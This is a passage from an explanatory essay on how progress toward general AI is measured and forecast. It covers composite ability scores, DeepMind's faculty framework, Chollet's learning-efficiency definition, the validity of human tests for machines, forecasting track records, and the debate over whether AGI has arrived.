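Here *s*₁ to *s*₁₀ are the ten scores, and *p* sets how far strengths can make up for weaknesses. When *p* is 1, the formula gives the ordinary average. As *p* approaches 0, it gives the geometric mean, and with negative values, weak scores lower the result even more. Fourati averages the results for all values of *p* from −1 to 1. On this measure, GPT-4 scores 7% and GPT-5 scores 24%.

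These totals depend on the number used in place of a zero score. A zero would make the average zero whenever *p* is zero or negative, so Fourati replaces it with a tiny positive number. If that number is 0.0001%, the GPT-5 scores in the table above give a geometric mean of about 15% and a combined total of about 23%. If it is 1%, they give 39% and 36%. The combined total changes by 13 points, even though no memory test could distinguish a score of 0.0001% from one of 1%.

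Fourati supports the measure by pointing out that 24% is closer than the ordinary average to GPT-5's results on ARC-AGI-2, which were between 10% and 18%. This is weak support, because a benchmark score depends on how hard the builders made the benchmark. A Google model later scored about 85% on the same test, which does not show that it was 85% of the way to general AI.

Some missing abilities matter more than others. A deaf mathematician might score zero for auditory processing, which would make her geometric mean zero, but nobody would say she lacks general intelligence. A person who cannot form new memories has a far more serious impairment. No formula that treats the ten abilities alike can reflect this difference, which is a good reason to look at the separate scores rather than a combined score.

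### Google DeepMind's comparison with people

Burnell and colleagues' framework, published in March 2026, compares a system with a sample of people on ten abilities, which they call faculties, without combining the results into a total score. Eight are basic: perception, generation (producing speech, text or actions), attention, learning, memory, reasoning, metacognition (knowing what one knows), and executive functions such as planning and self-control. The other two, problem solving and social cognition, combine several of the basic ones.

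The test has three stages. First, testers give the system many tasks for each faculty, keeping the questions private and varying their format and difficulty. An independent organisation checks the tasks and the results. The testers then give the same tasks to a large sample of adults under the same conditions. Finally, they work out what percentage of the sample the system outperforms on each faculty, and how uncertain each figure is.

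A system that scores above the human median on all ten faculties would do at least as well as half the sample on each one. Most people would not meet this standard. If the faculties were unrelated, only about one person in 1,000 would score above the median on all ten. People who are good at one tend to be good at others, so the actual share is higher, but still far below half. A system could therefore fall short of this standard and still be as broadly capable as most people.

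The framework is not yet a working test. Burnell and colleagues illustrate it with hypothetical AI systems and say that existing benchmarks leave large gaps. In an accompanying announcement, Burnell and Kelly invited outside researchers to build tests for the five faculties with the largest gaps: learning, metacognition, attention, executive functions and social cognition. Google offered $200,000 in prizes.

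Neither scale seems to have an official score for a 2026 model. In August 2026, the website of Hendrycks and colleagues still gave scores only for GPT-4 and GPT-5. *A minimal dynamical model of human-AI cognitive coevolution* (November 2026) still used the scores in their original table. The scales designed to measure the distance to general AI are therefore more out of date than the ordinary benchmarks they were meant to improve on.

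### Measuring how efficiently a system learns

A list of abilities can only include what its designers thought of. Chollet's definition of intelligence as learning efficiency avoids this problem. In simplified form, for systems that reach the same level of skill:

efficiency = difficulty of the new tasks / (built-in knowledge + experience)

Suppose two systems master tasks with a difficulty of 6, and both start with 1 unit of built-in knowledge. The one that needs 2 units of experience has an efficiency of 2, and the one that needs 11 has an efficiency of 0.5. DeepMind's AlphaStar, which reached the top rank in the video game StarCraft II, began by learning from 971,000 recorded human games. At ten minutes a game, that is about 18 years of continuous play. By Chollet's standard, AlphaStar was highly skilled but learned inefficiently.

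Nobody can calculate these quantities exactly, because Chollet defines them using the length of the shortest computer program that would do a given job, and no general method can find that program. The ARC-AGI tests are a practical substitute. They require only basic knowledge, such as what an object is, and limit how much practice a system gets during the test, but not during training.

Learning efficiency may also be more than one ability. *35 Thoughts About AGI and 1 About GPT-5* asks whether learning to drive in a few dozen hours, getting used to a new job and spotting the trick in a math problem are the same skill. Even ARC-AGI-3 combines several abilities, since ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Milestone Prize #1* (2026) describes it as rewarding fast learning, efficient exploration and setting one's own goals.

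### Do human tests measure the same thing in machines?

Psychologists measure reasoning with Raven's Progressive Matrices, an intelligence test in which people work out the rule behind a pattern of shapes. *AGI's Last Bottlenecks* (Khoja and Hiscott, 2025) reports that AI models did worse than most people when given the pictures. When the models received a written description of the same patterns, the best ones scored 15 to 40 points higher, which put them above most people. The picture version therefore seems to have measured how well the models read images more than how well they reason. Similarly, an engineer found that models did much worse on ARC-AGI puzzles when he enlarged the grids, a change that people would hardly notice.

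*When benchmark inferences do not compose* (2026) concludes that, in general, a score from a test designed for people needs separate evidence that it means the same thing for machines. Repeatable results are not enough, because a test can consistently measure the wrong thing.

Human intelligence tests are short, and they work partly because people's abilities are correlated, so we can infer a lot about untested abilities from a few tasks. GPT-5 got full marks for mathematics and none for remembering things from one day to the next, a combination that would be extraordinary in a person. If a model's abilities are less closely correlated than a person's, we can infer less from the same tests about what else it can do. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (2026) notes that researchers have debated general intelligence in machines largely without using the literature on human testing, where psychologists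 have long argued over such questions.

Burnell and colleagues answer part of this objection by looking only at what a system can do. If it succeeds on many varied tasks, it may not matter that it works differently from a brain. Hendrycks and colleagues advise graders to rephrase questions and try similar ones. These precautions make it more likely that a model that passes has the tested ability, but they don't justify assuming that it has untested ones.

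### From a score to a distance

The best-known score rose by 30 points in the 29 months between the release of GPT-4 in March 2023 and GPT-5 in August 2025. At that rate, the remaining 43 points would take about 42 months, and AI would reach 100% around the beginning of 2029.

The calculation doesn't work for memory storage, the one ability on which both models scored zero, because there is no trend from which to forecast when it will improve. If the other 33 missing points arrived at the same rate as before, they would take about 32 months, until spring 2028. A model would then score 90%, but its memory would still be as poor as GPT-4's.

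Khoja, who helped write the scale, and Hiscott make a better argument by considering what each missing point would require. They distinguish ordinary research and engineering from "standard breakthroughs" comparable to the first reasoning models, and from much rarer changes comparable to the transformer. They expect ordinary work to be enough for everything except memory storage. On one test of spatial reasoning, for example, GPT-4o scored 43.8% and GPT-5 scored 70.8%, while the human average was 88.9%. GPT-5 made up answers to more than 30% of the questions on a test of obscure facts, but Anthropic's models did so much less often, which suggests that the problem can be solved.

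Khoja and Hiscott's evidence is weaker for understanding how the physical world behaves. The best models did only slightly better than chance when shown videos and asked whether the events were physically plausible. Khoja and Hiscott say ordinary engineering could improve this too, but that is a hope based on progress in other areas.

Khoja and Hiscott think one standard breakthrough would probably be enough for memory storage. Khoja gave a 50% chance that a company will release a model scoring above 95% by the end of 2028, and an 80% chance by the end of 2030. In a later note on their article, he wrote that newer models had made him more confident.

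Even if that forecast comes true, a model that scores 95% or more may not be general AI, because the list of abilities might be incomplete. Burnell and colleagues also started from research on human thinking, but they made attention, metacognition and social cognition separate faculties. Hendrycks and colleagues spread social skills across several abilities and give only two points to understanding what other people think. They give speed ten points, while Burnell and colleagues measure it separately because it depends partly on hardware. Aguilera Briones adds that covering many subjects is different from coping with unfamiliar conditions, which the scale does not require.

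The last points may also be harder to gain than earlier ones. Developers have worked for years to reduce hallucinations, but neither GPT-4 nor GPT-5 earned any of the four points for avoiding them. Four points is a small part of the score, yet a model that often invents facts needs supervision in almost any job.

General AI may also need something that nobody has put on a list. No score can rule this out, because a test can only measure what its designers know to look for. The best evidence that nothing is missing would be a model that did well on the listed abilities and also succeeded at long, varied work that nobody had used to develop it. If the model failed at that work, its failures might reveal what was missing.

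### The first-step fallacy

The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus thought AI researchers had been making the same mistake since the 1950s. When they built a program that did something simple, they assumed it was the first step on a continuous path to human intelligence and that more work of the same kind would get them there. He called this the first-step fallacy and credited the idea to Yehoshua Bar-Hillel, an early researcher in machine translation. Dreyfus's brother Stuart compared it to claiming that the first monkey to climb a tree was making progress towards the moon. The monkey can get closer to the moon by climbing taller trees, but it can't reach the moon that way.

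The comparison shows why a rising score does not prove that the current method can reach the goal, but it doesn't show that AI is in the monkey's position. We know that trees cannot reach the moon because we know how tall they grow. Critics of AI similarly need a reason to think that the current method cannot produce a particular ability.

Lists of such abilities often include learning continuously, learning from few examples, planning in many nested steps, understanding video and being reliable enough to work unsupervised. Researchers who think general AI is near also mention some of these problems. According to Tom's Guide's *Google's AI chief says human-level AI could arrive by 2028*, Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, still wants to see progress on continuous learning, memory, reasoning and consistency.

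The usual reply is that larger models and more training have repeatedly overcome supposed barriers. For example, Bar-Hillel argued in 1960 that no computer could correctly translate "The box was in the pen" in a story about a child looking for his toys. A correct translation requires knowing that a box fits inside a playpen but not a writing pen, and he thought the idea of giving a machine so much general knowledge was absurd. Today's language models acquire such knowledge from text and translate the sentence easily.

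This record is a good reason to distrust claims that AI will never do something, but a weaker reason to expect every remaining barrier to fall soon, because people remember the barriers that fell and drop them from their lists of what remains. More computing power was not always enough. GPT-4 scored zero for on-the-spot reasoning, and GPT-5's seven points owe much to new ways of training models to reason. If continuous learning also needs a new method, its arrival will depend on when someone finds one, which is much harder to predict than the growth of computing power.

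Lists of unsolved problems can still help measure progress if each problem comes with a test. To test continuous learning, researchers could give a system a new job for a month, without retraining it or rewriting its instructions, and check whether it makes fewer mistakes in the last week than in the first. A clear success would remove the problem from the list.

### How forecasts have fared

In 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute asked AI experts and superforecasters (people with excellent forecasting records) to predict several AI results. The superforecasters gave AI a 2.3% chance of reaching gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and the experts gave it 8.6%. AI systems reached that level in July 2025. Across this question and three about benchmarks, the superforecasters gave the outcomes that occurred an average probability of 9.7%, compared with 24.6%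 for the experts. Both groups expected slower progress, although the experts' forecasts were better.

The AI Futures Project, which published the *AI 2027* scenario, made the opposite mistake. When it graded the scenario's predictions for 2025, it found that measurable progress had been about 65% as fast as predicted. At that rate, changes expected within a year would take about 18 months. The project moved its forecasts later at the end of 2025, then earlier again in April 2026.

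These records concern test results and other near-term developments. No forecast of general AI's arrival has a comparable record, because most of the dates are still in the future and people disagree about what would count as general AI. Sarma and colleagues find that much of the apparent disagreement over dates comes from different definitions. A forecaster who is good at predicting mathematics scores may also be wrong about continuous learning.

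Individual experts change their minds quickly. Tom's Guide reports that Hassabis said in December 2025 that AGI could be five to ten years away. By May 2026 he suggested around 2030, and he has since moved to 2028 or 2029. He has also acknowledged that some of his urgent language was meant to make governments and the public pay attention. The podcast host Wiblin says the programmer Andrej Karpathy called AI agents "slop" in October 2025 and praised them as "alien tools" two months later. Changing one's mind in response to new evidence is reasonable, but such large changes within a few months show that the earlier estimates were unreliable.

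Khoja's forecast has the advantage of specifying a scale and a threshold. Hendrycks and colleagues did the same in October 2025, when they wrote that a score of 100% was unlikely within a year. Nobody has reported such a score, but this hardly tests the prediction, because nobody has reported any new scores at all. Forecasts on this scale can be checked only if someone keeps grading new models.

### Has general AI already arrived?

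Early in 2026, Eddy Keming Chen and three colleagues argued in *Nature* that AI already has human-level general intelligence. They pointed out that people count as generally intelligent without being perfect or able to do everything, and said machines should not be held to a higher standard. Their evidence included success in the Turing test, in which a judge holds a written conversation and tries to tell whether the other side is a person.

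Quattrociocchi, Capraro and Marcus replied in the same journal. A longer version of their reply, *Rumors of AGI's arrival have been greatly exaggerated*, argues that Chen's group confused success on tests with general intelligence. They write that AGI originally meant flexible competence in unfamiliar situations, and that a chatbot can pass the Turing test by using conversational tricks on gullible judges. They accept that a system with general intelligence would probably score well on tests, but deny that scoring well proves a system has it.

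They also argue that similar behaviour can come from very different processes. Pigeons can learn to pick out photographs with people in them, even ones they have never seen, without being able to reason about people. In one experiment, language models and people often gave news sources the same reliability ratings but used different criteria. When the evidence was thin or contradictory, people often withheld judgment, while the models answered confidently.

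The news experiment is their best evidence because it connects a difference in process to a difference in behaviour. Users would notice the fault of answering confidently from thin evidence. Without such a connection, the argument would rule out any machine that does not think like a person, however well it performed. Their economic evidence, an estimate that AI will raise productivity by no more than 0.66% over ten years, is less convincing because AI's effect on the economy also depends on its cost and adoption.

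The reply appeared months before GPT-6 Astra learned to play unfamiliar games as efficiently as people. Astra's result weakens the reply's claim that AI cannot cope with anything new. It does less to weaken the other objections in the reply, that models lack lasting goals of their own and depend on people to set their tasks and correct their work.

The argument started again in September, after Jensen Huang's announcement about Astra. Marcus rejected Huang's claim, and Forrester's *AGI Has Arrived, But It's Just Barely Competent* criticises him for changing his standard. Marcus co-authored the scale by Hendrycks and colleagues but now uses ten requirements from a bet, several of which Forrester thinks describe superintelligence.

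Forrester concludes that general AI is here, based on criteria it published in August 2025: learning new skills, collaborating, and building software tools. It finds that Astra barely meets them, because Astra forgets what it has learned when a session ends and cannot build up a shared understanding with a colleague over months. Setting the criteria in advance makes the verdict easier to check. But Forrester's lowest level of AGI only has to work within a specific field under close supervision, which is much less than matching people across the full range of cognitive tasks. By that stricter definition, Astra's forgetting is enough to show that it is not yet general AI.
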